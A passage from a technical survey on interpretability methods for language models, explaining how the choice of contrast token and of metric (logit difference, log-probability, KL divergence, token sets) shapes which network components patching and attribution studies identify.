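$$\Delta\mathrm{LD}=\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\mathrm{LD}+\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(\Delta d+\Delta r)$$

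Here $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the standard deviations before and after the intervention. The term $\Delta d$ is the change in the component's own contribution to the difference, and $\Delta r$ is the total change in the contributions of all later components, both calculated with the original $\sigma$. The equation leaves out a small constant that the normalisation adds to the difference.

A component that raises both logits equally has $\Delta d=0$. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, its direct effect on the difference is exactly zero, so direct logit attribution can't detect it. Its total effect is zero only if the other two terms are also zero or cancel each other. In the example with D and G, $\Delta r=-0.7$. If removing D also makes $\sigma$ about 2% smaller, so that $\sigma/\sigma'=1.02$, the difference changes by $0.02\times 3-1.02\times 0.7\approx-0.65$.

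The last MLP has no components after it, so $\Delta r$ is always zero for its neurons and only rescaling remains. In a model without layer normalisation, there is no rescaling either, so a shared contribution from the last MLP has no effect on the difference. A shared contribution from earlier in the network leaves the logit difference unchanged only if its effects through later components also change both tokens' logits equally.

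## How the choice of foil changes the mechanism reported

Whether a contribution is shared depends on which two tokens are compared. In the toy model, component A's contribution cancels when the foil is "John", but it would not cancel if the foil were "the", because A adds nothing to that token's logit. Changing the foil therefore changes which components seem to matter, even though the network, prompt and target stay the same.

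### Replacing one foil with another

Suppose a component adds $a_t$ to the target's logit, $a_1$ to the logit of foil $f_1$ and $a_2$ to that of foil $f_2$. Its contribution to the logit difference is $d_1=a_t-a_1$ with the first foil and $d_2=a_t-a_2$ with the second, so

$$d_2-d_1=a_1-a_2$$

When one foil replaces another, a component's score changes by that component's contribution to the logit difference between the two foils. This change is the same for every target.

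These are the contributions in the toy model with "Mary" as the target and three different foils:

| Component | Foil "John" | Foil "Alice" | Foil "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: promotes names | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B: moves the indirect object | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: suppresses the subject | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: boosts names in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E: prior for common words | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 2 |

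"John" and "Alice" have the same logit, so "Mary" leads each by 3, but different components produce the two leads. The lead over "John" comes from copying the indirect object and suppressing the subject. Suppressing "John" doesn't help against "Alice", where the lead comes from the fact that "Mary" occurs in the prompt and "Alice" does not. When the foil is "the", A becomes the most helpful component and E favors "the" over "Mary". Only B has the same score against all three foils, because it adds nothing to any of their logits.

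The same identity holds for patching if the researcher keeps the intervention fixed and changes only the pair of logits. But the usual patching score divides by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences, and that gap depends on the foil. Many researchers also take the foil from the corrupted prompt, so a new foil comes with a new prompt, which changes the cause-side contrast too.

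The effect could be large in trained models. In factual recall, changing the foil for "France" from "China" to "iron" would bring the relation heads back into the explanation. A token frequency neuron's score also depends on how common the foil is.

### Barking rather than crying or walking

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, were the first to test contrastive explanations of language models systematically. They scored the words of the prompt, not the network's components. One of their methods erases a word by setting its embedding to zero and measures the effect on the target and the foil. If $q_t$ and $q_f$ are the model's outputs for the two tokens, such as their logits, the score of word $i$ is

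$$\big(q_t(x)-q_t(x_{\neg i})\big)-\big(q_f(x)-q_f(x_{\neg i})\big)$$

where $x$ is the full prompt and $x_{\neg i}$ is the prompt without word $i$. With logits, this is how far the logit difference falls when the word disappears.

Erasing every word in turn is slow, so they also used the gradient, which approximates the effect of small changes to a word's embedding $x_i$:

$$g_i=\nabla_{x_i}\big(q_t(x)-q_f(x)\big)$$

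Gradient × input scores each input token by the dot product $g_i\cdot x_i$, while gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the entries of $g_i$. The foil-change identity applies to erasure and to gradient × input, since both subtract a score for the foil from a score for the target. It doesn't apply to gradient norm, because the norm of the difference between two gradients generally isn't the difference between their norms.

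The main example in "Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Without a foil, methods such as gradient × input usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" do too. With "crying" as the foil, "dog" makes "barking" more likely relative to "crying". With "walking" as the foil, the important word is "stop", presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

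Yin and Neubig tested such explanations on sentences in which they already knew which word should matter. They took the sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", with "herself" as the foil, the deciding word is "teenagers". They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. The paper mentions 12 grammatical patterns, but its tables list 11.

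On average, the explanations with a foil ranked the deciding word higher, but the results for individual patterns were more mixed. Each model had 33 comparisons, one for each combination of three methods and 11 patterns. Adding the foil improved the rank in 23 of them for the largest GPT-2 model and in 18 for GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters.

Contrastive explanations of GPT-2 fail most clearly on sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", with "mice" as the foil, where the deciding word, "this", comes immediately before the prediction. Gradient × input scored 0.98 without a foil and 0.51 with one. But a method that usually picks the preceding word will score well on these sentences whether or not it has found the right evidence. When an adjective separated the two words, as in "this upset child", the score was only 0.35 without a foil and 0.45 with one. Yin and Neubig found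 that the benefit of a foil generally grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, dropped two of the patterns as poor tests because many of their sentences had more than one clue. In "Many people have", for example, "many" and "people" both show that the verb should be plural. Their own method, which divides the target-minus-foil logit difference among layers and input words, matched the known evidence better than the gradient and erasure methods. The gradient and erasure methods also disagreed with one another on a sentence where the choice was between "has" and "have", so the explanation depends on the method as well as the foil.

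Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation. With gradient × input they were right 64.0% of the time without a foil and 65.6% with one, and with erasure 63.1% and 64.6%. Adding a foil therefore improved accuracy by only about 1.5 points, with a p-value of 0.05. It had a much larger effect on the students' opinion of the erasure explanations, which they called useful 46.5% of the time without a foil and 64.9% with one.

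Yin and Neubig grouped foils by the evidence in their explanations. They took the ten most frequent words in each major part of speech as targets. For each target, they computed explanations in 500 Wikipedia sentences against each of 10,000 foils, then clustered the foils whose explanations gave similar scores to the same words. With "black" as the target, one cluster contained colours such as "white", "red" and "green", and another contained words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "American". With "he" as the target, "she", "her" and "herself" were in the same cluster.

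The evidence GPT-2 used to predict "girl" depended on the foil. Against men's names, it relied on words that refer to women, such as "Veronica" and "she". Against inanimate objects such as "window", it relied on words for people and what they do, such as "delegate" and "invented". The clusters of foils also differ from a simple grouping by meaning. The nearest neighbours of "fruit" in the model's embeddings are mostly foods, but when the target is "man", "fruit" falls into a cluster with "ship", "glass" and "smoke", which are all inanimate.

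These are selected examples, and Yin and Neubig give no overall measure of how distinct the clusters are. The examples show that the same target can depend on different words for different foils, but not that it depends on different components. The same attention head could copy evidence from "dog" in one comparison and from "stop" in another, and two heads could read the same word.

### Stated and memorised answers

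The most relevant evidence about components comes from prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorised. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model can answer with the memorised capital, Warsaw, or the stated one, London. Yu and colleagues computed each attention head's direct contribution to the logit difference between the two cities. They called heads that favoured the memorised city "memory heads" and those that favoured the stated city "in-context heads".

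They picked a single memory head in Pythia-1.4b by comparing two logits, then multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, which reverses and shrinks its contribution. Over 62,992 prompts, the share of the model's answers that gave the stated city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that gave the memorised city fell from 43% to 4%.

The comparison doesn't fully justify the name "memory head". A head that raised the logits of all Polish cities equally would favour Warsaw over London, but would contribute nothing if the foil were Kraków. Yu and colleagues examined the weights of their memory head and found that it promotes geographical words. They concluded that it carries knowledge of one domain rather than a general preference for the truth. When they applied the same change to questions from many domains, the model gave both the memorised and the stated answers less often.

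The figures for the capitals also suggest an effect on answers other than the two cities. The stated city gained about 60 percentage points and the memorised city lost 39, so about 21 points must have come from answers that Yu and colleagues counted as neither. The logit difference between Warsaw and London would not have shown this.

A head can also favour the memorised answer merely by lowering the logit of the one stated in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) measures how much each head in Pythia-6.9b contributes to the logit difference between a true, memorised answer and a false, stated one. A later account of this research, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), looks at two heads that strongly favour the true answer, the negative name mover heads of GPT-2 small. They lower the logit of the false answer by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other heads do, and add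 less to the logit of the true answer than is average for their layers. By the foil-change identity, replacing the false answer with a token these heads don't affect would lower their scores by those amounts, probably leaving little of their apparent support for the true answer.

If both candidates come from the prompt, any general tendency to copy from the prompt supports both and cancels in the comparison. In *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025), for example, Gemma-2 has to continue a sentence after "with" by copying one of two phrases from the context, one naming an attribute and the other an instrument. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the copying tendency supports only the stated city, so it is a large part of what the comparison measures.

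The prompt can change a head's role even when the two answers stay the same. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) removed heads from Gemma-2b one at a time. When a single sentence in the prompt contradicted the model, removing one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the capital stated in the prompt by 0.13. When a coherent passage supported the false claim, removing the same head lowered that probability by 0.17. Of the four heads whose removal raised this probability most with single sentences, two lowered it when they were removed with passages.

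Larger and newer models are just as sensitive to the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated Yu and colleagues' behavioural experiments on 31 models. Rewording the question alone changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. They also found that Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test, so these models were not rejecting a memory when they repeated a false author from the prompt. If a model has not memorised the "memorised" answer, that answer is just another unlikely token, and contrasting it with the prompt's answer doesn't measure a conflict between memory and context.

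These comparisons all use one pair of answers per prompt. They show that a head's role depends on the pair and on the prompt, but they don't measure how much the ranking of heads would change if only the foil changed.

### When several foils give similar explanations

In their study of benchmark mistakes, Tan and colleagues scored input tokens and varied only the foil, keeping the model's wrong token as the target. For 12 randomly chosen mistakes, they built three more pairs with other plausible foils. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens that most supported the wrong choice in the original comparison were also in the top ten for an alternative pair.

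This overlap is much more than expected by chance. Prompts in one of their benchmarks, an instruction-following test, average 54 tokens, and two random sets of ten tokens from such a prompt would share about two. Twelve cases are few, but the result suggests that a reasonable change of foil often doesn't change the main evidence.

The measure favours stability, however, because the target stays the same and whatever supports it counts in every comparison. The overlap also leaves out tokens that support a foil, since it covers only the highest positive scores and those tokens get negative ones. Negative scores matter for Tan and colleagues' diagnoses. In the example where Qwen3-0.6B writes a forbidden comma, the word "commas" did not count against the comma, and they conclude from this that the model gave too little weight to the instruction. This kind of diagnosis could change with the foil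 even if the top ten is stable.

Their rule that a foil must lead to a correct continuation also limits how much the foils can differ. They first take the highest-ranked token that works from the model's own ten most likely tokens. If none does, they try the ten most likely tokens of a larger model from the same family, and if that also fails, they choose a token by hand. Because numerical rounding alone can change the logit difference by about 0.5, they also require the wrong token to lead the foil by more than 1 logit, which makes it at least 2.7 times as probable.

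Only 17.0% to 40.7% of the mistakes pass these tests, with the lowest rate in long agent tasks and the highest in mathematics. Mistakes usually failed because no foil could be found, which ruled out about two thirds of those in the agent and instruction-following tasks. In programming, the more common problem was identifying the first wrong token. Results from the mistakes that pass may not apply to those that can't be fixed by changing a single token.

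Some mistakes involve several tokens, either because small errors add up or because the model may need to replace a whole phrase. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest contrasting phrases or reasoning steps in future work. A natural extension of the logit difference would be the total log-probability of one phrase minus that of another. But this would add up differences from several positions, and after the first word each phrase would give the model a different context, so the comparison would no longer come from a single run.

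Text classifiers provide further evidence of stability. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with and without a foil on four datasets, using three kinds of model in three sizes each. The two kinds of explanation largely agreed, and so did the words that human annotators marked in the two settings. The study tested the effect of adding a foil, but not of switching from one foil to another. Jacovi and colleagues found that word overlap mattered for one foil and hardly at all for the other, which shows that the choice of foil can make a great difference even among three classes.

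### Rules for choosing a foil

The sources use four main rules.

| Foil | Example | What the comparison isolates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corrupted prompt's answer | "Paris" rather than "Rome" | The effect of what differs between the prompts | The foil was never a serious rival on the clean prompt |
| The highest-ranked rival | "Mary" rather than "the" | Why the model did not produce its next choice | The foil varies from prompt to prompt |
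| A grammatical minimal pair | "has" rather than "have" | One grammatical feature | The choice of verb cancels |
| A token that repairs the output | " and" rather than a comma | The point at which the model went wrong | No such token may exist |

An advantage of using the corrupted prompt's answer as the foil is that the cause-side and effect-side contrasts match. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) follows this rule with pairs of prompts that differ only in a word such as "not", using the correct answer to each prompt as the two candidates. The rule is good for finding how the negation changes the answer, but less suitable for explaining an output if the model would never have confused the two answers.

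The highest-ranked rival is the token that greedy decoding would have produced if the target were unavailable. It is therefore a natural foil for explaining an output, but it is unstable. In the TransformerLens example, the logit of "the" is only 0.03 above that of "John". A change slightly larger than this gap would replace one foil with the other. In the toy model, that replacement takes A's score from 3 to 0 and E's from −4 to 0. An average over many prompts could therefore mix comparisons between names with comparisons between a name and an article.

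With a minimal pair, the researcher knows in advance which feature the contrast tests. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) uses "has" and "have" to study how Gemma 2B makes a verb agree with its subject. The subjects of the clean and corrupted prompts differ in number, so the foil is also the corrupted prompt's answer and the two rules coincide. Similarly, the usual foil in the IOI task is the other name in the sentence, which is also the corrupted prompt's answer. Such tasks are convenient partly because they leave little choice of foil.

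When studying errors, a suitable foil is the token that would correct the error, and sometimes the choice is obvious. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics, where the right sign is the natural foil for the wrong one. It measures how far the wrong sign's logit exceeds the right sign's and tests single attention heads. In a Qwen model, removing the most promising head changed this difference by only 0.17 logits and corrected none of 147 errors. Zeroing all the attention heads in that head's layer also corrected none. Even with an obvious foil, a component that contributes to the logit difference may not be able to change the output.

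Often the foil is left implicit. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that people tend to infer it from context and that researchers still debate how to select it. An implicit foil can mislead readers. Jacovi and colleagues warn that a reader may have a different foil in mind from the one behind the explanation, and they recommend stating it. In tasks with no natural foil, some researchers avoid choosing one. For example, Chen and colleagues use a logit difference for the IOI task but a centred logit for ordinary text.

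### Are foil-dependent explanations arbitrary?

One could take the dependence on the foil as a reason to distrust contrastive explanations altogether:

1. The network does the same computation whichever foil the researcher has in mind.
2. Different foils can lead to different mechanisms, as "John" and "Alice" do in the toy model.
3. Nothing in the network marks one foil as the correct one.
4. The reported mechanism therefore reflects the researcher's choice and not the network.

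The first three statements are true, but the fourth doesn't follow. Once the target, foil, components and intervention are fixed, anyone who repeats the measurement should get the same scores. A researcher can choose to compare "Mary" with "Alice", but the network determines that D adds 1 to "Mary" and 0 to "Alice". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that attribution methods that seem to compete often explain different targets, credit different features or use different scores. Yin and Neubig's foils are one of its examples of a change of score.

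The answers for different foils also constrain one another. If $d(t,f)$ is a component's contribution to the difference between $t$ and $f$, then

$$d(\text{Mary},\text{the})=d(\text{Mary},\text{John})+d(\text{John},\text{the})$$

For A this gives 3 = 0 + 3, and for C it gives 0 = 1 − 1. Explanations with different foils therefore come from the same table of contributions, and inconsistent numbers would indicate an error. If the explanations were arbitrary, they would not have to agree in this way.

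This reply works better for the scores than for the circuits that researchers build from them, because lists of important components don't add up as scores do. Component C affects the difference between "Mary" and "John" and the difference between "John" and "the", but not the difference between "Mary" and "the". Combining the lists for the first two differences would wrongly put C on the list for the third.

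The reply also depends on researchers stating their question. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* calls any component orthogonal to the direction between two answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", "irrelevant to the task". That is reasonable if the task is to choose between Paris and Rome. But to name the capital of France, the model also has to prefer a city to other kinds of word, and the components that do this may be orthogonal to that direction.

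If a researcher tries ten foils and reports only the one with the neatest circuit, the explanation is true, but the researcher chose the contrast for its result. Choosing the foil by a stated rule before looking at the components would prevent this, as would reporting several foils. A component such as B, which has the same score against all of them, supports a broader claim than one that matters only when the foil is "John".

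### Measuring foil-dependence in components

An experiment could measure how much the foil matters for components at little extra cost. Direct logit attribution can give a component's contribution to every token's logit at once, and every patched run already produces the whole list of logits. Testing 100 foils needs no more runs of the network than testing one. With the IOI task, the experiment could go as follows:

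1. Keep the prompt and the target fixed, and choose three groups of foils: the other name in the sentence, names that don't occur in it, and words that aren't names, such as "the" and "them".
2. Corrupt each prompt by replacing its names with unrelated ones, so that the corrupted prompt doesn't favour any of the foils. Use the same corruption for every foil.
3. Patch each component and record the change in every logit, in addition to its direct contribution.
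4. Compare the ranking of components across foils, both within a group and between groups.
5. Keep only the components that rank highest for one foil, replace the rest with their average outputs, and measure the logit difference for the other foils.

The foil-change identity supplies a simple measure for each component. Since $a_t$ is the same for every foil, the spread of the component's scores equals the spread of its contributions to the foils:

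$$\operatorname{Var}_f(a_t-a_f)=\operatorname{Var}_f(a_f)$$

Across the toy model's three foils, the standard deviation is 0 for B, 0.5 for C and D, 1.4 for A and 1.9 for E. For a real component, the researcher would compare the standard deviation with the size of the component's typical score. Each group of foils should include both common and rare words, since otherwise an effect of word frequency could be mistaken for a difference between kinds of foil.

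Some agreement between foils is inevitable because they share a target. If the unembedding vectors of the target and two foils are equally far from each other, they form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the two foils to the target are 60° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Even components with random outputs would then have scores that correlate at about 0.5 across the two foils. A researcher should compute this baseline from the actual vectors for each pair of foils. Comparing scores for the same foil on two halves of the prompts shows how much agreement the noise in the data allows.

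For GPT-2 small, the name movers should keep much of their score against every foil, because they raise the logit of "Mary" itself. The S-inhibition heads should score lower when an absent name replaces "John" as the foil, since one of their functions is to stop the name movers from copying "John". Any component that promotes names in general should score close to zero against "John" or an absent name, and much higher against "the". If the component rankings for "John" and for absent names agreed almost as well as rankings from two halves of the data, the IOI circuit would explain why the model prefers "Mary" to names in general. If they agreed no better than the geometric baseline, the circuit would explain little more than the preference for "Mary" over "John".

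## Comparing the answer with many tokens at once

A researcher who doesn't want an explanation to depend on one foil can use a measure without a specified foil, such as the target's probability. Such a measure still compares the target with other tokens, so choosing it means choosing those tokens and how much each one counts.

### Four measures with one formula

Suppose an intervention changes the logit of each token $v$ by a small amount $\Delta\ell_v$. Four common measures then change by

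$$\Delta\ell_{\text{target}}-\sum_v w_v\,\Delta\ell_v$$

where the weights $w_v$ add up to 1. Each measure rises if the target's logit rises by more than a weighted average of all the logits. The four measures differ only in their weights:

| Measure | Definition | Weight on token $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $\ell_{\text{target}}-\ell_{\text{foil}}$ | 1 for the foil, 0 for the rest |
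| Mean-centred logit | $\ell_{\text{target}}-\frac1V\sum_v \ell_v$ | $1/V$ for all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary |
| Log-probability | $\ell_{\text{target}}-\log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$ | $p_v$, its probability |
| Log-odds | $\ell_{\text{target}}-\log\sum_{v\neq \text{target}} e^{\ell_v}$ | $p_v/(1-p_{\text{target}})$, with 0 for the target |

The formula is exact for the first two measures, however large the change in the logits. For the last two, it holds only for small changes because their weights are probabilities, which shift as the logits change. Since the weights add up to 1, adding a constant to every logit leaves all four measures unchanged.

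The logit difference concerns the question "why Mary rather than John?", while the log-odds concern "why Mary rather than anything else?". If "Mary" has a probability of 49% and "John" 1.4%, the logit difference is 3.56, but the log-odds are −0.04 because all the other tokens together are slightly more likely than "Mary".

Log-probability is an odd comparison because the target is one of the tokens it is compared with. If "Mary" has a probability of 81%, raising its logit slightly also raises the weighted average by 81% as much, so the log-probability rises by only 19% of the increase.

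In the TransformerLens example, "Mary" has a probability of 70.07% and the other tokens share 29.93%. "John" has 4.54%, so its weight in the log-odds is 4.54/29.93, or 15%. "The" gets 16%, "them" gets 14%, and the tokens outside the top six together get 42%. A logit difference with "John" as the foil puts all the weight on "John".

The toy model of five components shows how much the weights matter. These are the first-order contributions to each measure, with "Mary" as the target:

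| Component | Logit difference (foil "John") | Mean-centred logit | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: promotes names | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1.73 |
| B: moves the indirect object | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 2 |
| C: suppresses the subject | 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| D: boosts names in the prompt | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| E: prior for common words | 0 | −1 | −0.44 | −2.30 |

Component A adds 3 to the logit of every name and nothing to that of "the", so its score under each measure is 3 times the weight that measure gives "the". That weight is 0 for the logit difference, 0.25 for the mean-centred logit and 0.11 for log-probability. For log-odds it is 0.58, because "the" has 58% of the probability not assigned to "Mary". In general, a measure picks up a contribution shared by a group of tokens only to the extent that it gives weight to tokens outside that group.

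Mean-centring gives most of its weight to tokens that are unlikely to come next. If 1,000 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were names, a component that added 3 to the logits of all of them would score 2.94, nearly the full 3. A component that added 3 to the logits of the 1,000 most plausible next words, including "Mary", "John", "the" and "them", would get the same score, although it would hardly raise "Mary" relative to any other likely word. Log-probability would give the second component a score close to zero.

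Attribution graphs, a kind of circuit diagram that Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace the mean-centred logits of several likely next tokens back through the network. A token's mean-centred logit is its logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A component like A can therefore appear in such a graph as support for "Mary". To ask why the model preferred "Mary" to "John", a researcher can subtract each component's contribution to "John" from its contribution to "Mary", which gives its contribution to the logit difference.

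### Small changes and whole removals

Removing A from the toy model lowers the log-probability of "Mary" by 1.13, more than three times its first-order score of 0.33. The log-odds fall by 2.48, compared with a first-order score of 1.73.

The reason is saturation. While A is in place, "Mary" is already so likely that small changes in A hardly affect its log-probability. As A is removed, "the" becomes more probable and gets more weight, so the slope of the log-probability rises from 3 × 0.11 = 0.33 to 3 × 0.71 = 2.14, with an average of 1.13. The slope of the log-odds rises only from 1.73 to 2.89, because its weights leave out "Mary", and "the" already had most of the remaining probability.

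The first-order score can also overstate an effect. E has a first-order score of −0.44, but removing it raises the log-probability of "Mary" by only 0.11, because "the" soon becomes too unlikely to affect that log-probability much.

Many fast methods for finding circuits use a gradient to make a first-order estimate of a patch's effect. With log-probability as the measure, this estimate can badly underrate a component when the model is confident, because log-probability saturates. One remedy, used by EAP-IG, is to average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes EAP-IG as the current state-of-the-art method. The logit difference avoids this saturation because its weights on the logits never change, although the layers before the logits can still respond nonlinearly.

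### Why probability misses negative heads

Probability distorts effects more than log-probability does. A small change in the log-odds changes the target's probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so a component appears to matter most when the target is near 50% and hardly at all near 0% or 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. In their example, which uses GPT-2 medium and a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's city, a modest rise in the logit difference around layer 17 produced a jump in probability. The probability and log-probability then levelled off.

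Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these measures in patching experiments. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on the IOI task and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", they detected both negative name movers using the logit difference but only one using probability.

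The miss occurred because the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head needed an effect of about −0.027 to count as detected, which meant removing nine tenths of that probability. The negative head in layer 11 scored −0.022. With random noise as the corruption, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, and the probability metric detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither head, but the logit difference still detected them.

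The measures mostly agreed on the other classes of head. With token replacement, both found three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the two induction heads and only one of the three name movers. The choice of corruption mattered more for the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda changed the two names in the first clause instead of the second "John", almost every combination of measure and corruption found all three name movers.

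The measure made a larger difference in factual recall. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, at each word of prompts such as the one about the Eiffel Tower. They then divided the total effect at the last token of the subject by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
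| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the last token appears to matter more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but less when measured by the logit difference. The exponential in the softmax probably explains much of this disagreement. When the target is very unlikely, raising its log-odds by 3 increases its probability about eleven times as much as raising them by 1, so probability exaggerates the largest effects. A sharp peak in a plot of probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the network stores a fact in one place.

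Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, partly because it excludes a head that boosts all names. They called such a head important but did not want to count it as part of the IOI circuit. They also noted that no measure will detect such a head if the intervention doesn't affect it, as happened with the relation heads in factual recall.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence needs no target. It measures how far the output distribution $q$ of an altered run is from the distribution $p$ of the clean run:

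$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p_v\log\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

If a patch moves a corrupted run closer to the clean one, the KL divergence falls by $\sum_v p_v\,\Delta\log q_v$. This is the average change in log-probability when each token is treated as the target and weighted by its probability in the clean run, $p_v$. On an IOI prompt where the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, about half of the weight goes to other tokens.

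Removing A from the toy model produces a divergence of 0.80, compared with 0.41 for B, 0.32 for E, 0.08 for D and 0.03 for C. KL divergence doesn't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones, so E ranks third even though removing it makes "Mary" more likely.

KL divergence's lack of a sign is useful for judging a circuit that leaves out the negative heads, because KL will show that the output has changed even if the logit difference has not. Heimersheim and Nanda consider KL a good measure for comparing the full output, but warn that it also tracks variation the researcher may not care about, such as a shift from "the" to "them" on an IOI prompt.

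KL divergence can also be hard to compute accurately. Most connections in a network have little effect on any given prompt, so removing one leaves $q$ nearly equal to $p$. If the logits change by small amounts $\Delta\ell_v$, then

$$D(p\,\|\,q)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p(\Delta\ell)$$

The KL divergence is on the order of the square of a small number, but a program computes it by adding much larger positive and negative terms, so the rounding errors can exceed the result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, checked the KL scores that a circuit-finding library gives to single connections. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the score was negative or off by more than 10% for 19% of connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task and 46% on a task about years, and for 59% of connections in GPT-2 medium on the IOI task.

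The errors were in scores below about one millionth, so the 1,000 highest-scoring connections stayed the same. But in 16-bit arithmetic, only 38% of the top 1,000 in GPT-2 medium were correct. Computing the divergence directly from the logits, instead of from rounded probabilities, removed almost all the errors.

Wu and colleagues ran into a different numerical problem when some of Pythia-160M's probabilities were too small for the computer to represent and became zero. This made the KL divergence infinite, so they reported differences between logits and between probabilities instead. Their experiments with KL did not lead to qualitatively different conclusions.

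KL can be unreliable when outputs are nearly certain, even if the arithmetic is accurate. The evidence comes from research on written reasoning, not circuits. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) blocked a model's answer from attending to the prompt, so that only the written reasoning could inform it, and used KL to measure how much the answer changed. In a model whose training had made its answers nearly certain, KL depended strongly on the small uncertainty that remained, but not in a consistent direction. A measure based on gradients varied more smoothly. Researchers studying circuits in very confident models should check for the same problem, though it may not be equally severe there.

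### Sets of right and wrong tokens

Some prompts have many right answers. Any two-digit ending above 32 is acceptable after "The siege lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13", and any singular verb is acceptable after "The book on the table". Researchers handle such prompts by comparing a set of right tokens $R$ with a set of wrong tokens $W$, in one of several ways.

Wu and colleagues subtract the total probability of $W$ from that of $R$. Unlike a logit difference, this measure is affected by contributions that $R$ and $W$ share. Suppose the right endings have a total probability of 50% and the wrong ones 10%. A component that adds the same amount to every number's logit might raise these to 75% and 15%. The difference then grows from 40 to 60 percentage points, although the right endings are still five times as likely as the wrong ones.

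One can also compare logits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average logit of the wrong tokens from the average logit of the right ones. Wu and colleagues describe a version that subtracts sums, which is reliable only if the sets are the same size. With 1332 as the starting year, there are 67 right endings and 33 wrong ones, so adding 1 to every logit would raise the difference between the sums by 34 without changing any probability. Wu and colleagues used probabilities for tasks with many right answers, which avoids this problem. Averages avoid it too, but they give an ending the model would never produce as much weight as the most likely ending.

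A third option is the log of the ratio between the two total probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\sum_{v\in R}p_v}{\sum_{v\in W}p_v}$$

Within each set, this gives more weight to the more likely tokens. It also includes three of the four measures in the first table as special cases. When $R$ contains only the target, it equals the logit difference if $W$ contains only the foil, the log-odds if $W$ contains every other token, and the log-probability if $W$ is the whole vocabulary.

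Sets also make it possible to measure the choice of a name separately from the choice among names:

$$\log p(\text{Mary})=\log p(\text{name})+\log p(\text{Mary}\mid\text{name})$$

In the toy model, removing A lowers the first term by 1.13 and leaves the second unchanged. Removing B lowers the first term by 0.34 and the second by 0.46, because B raises only "Mary", which also makes a name more likely. The same calculation on GPT-2 small would show how much of the name movers' effect is to make names more likely relative to other words. It requires a list of the names in the vocabulary and would count any name missing from that list as another word.

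For multiple-choice questions, the natural set of tokens to compare is the answer letters. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) studied how Llama 3.2 1B's answers change when it is told to answer as a persona, such as an "Asian student" or a "good student". They measured the change in the right letter's logit minus the average change over all four letters, which is essentially the score that Lieberum and colleagues used for Chinchilla. They chose this score to credit components that lower the wrong letters' logits, which the right letter's logit alone would miss.

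This score is three quarters of the difference between the change in the right letter and the average change in the three wrong ones. Like the Chinchilla score, it misses components that raise all four letters equally. The paper's other measure, whether the right letter became the highest of the four, misses them too. If a persona made the model less likely to answer with a letter, neither measure would show it.

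### Reading the top of the vocabulary

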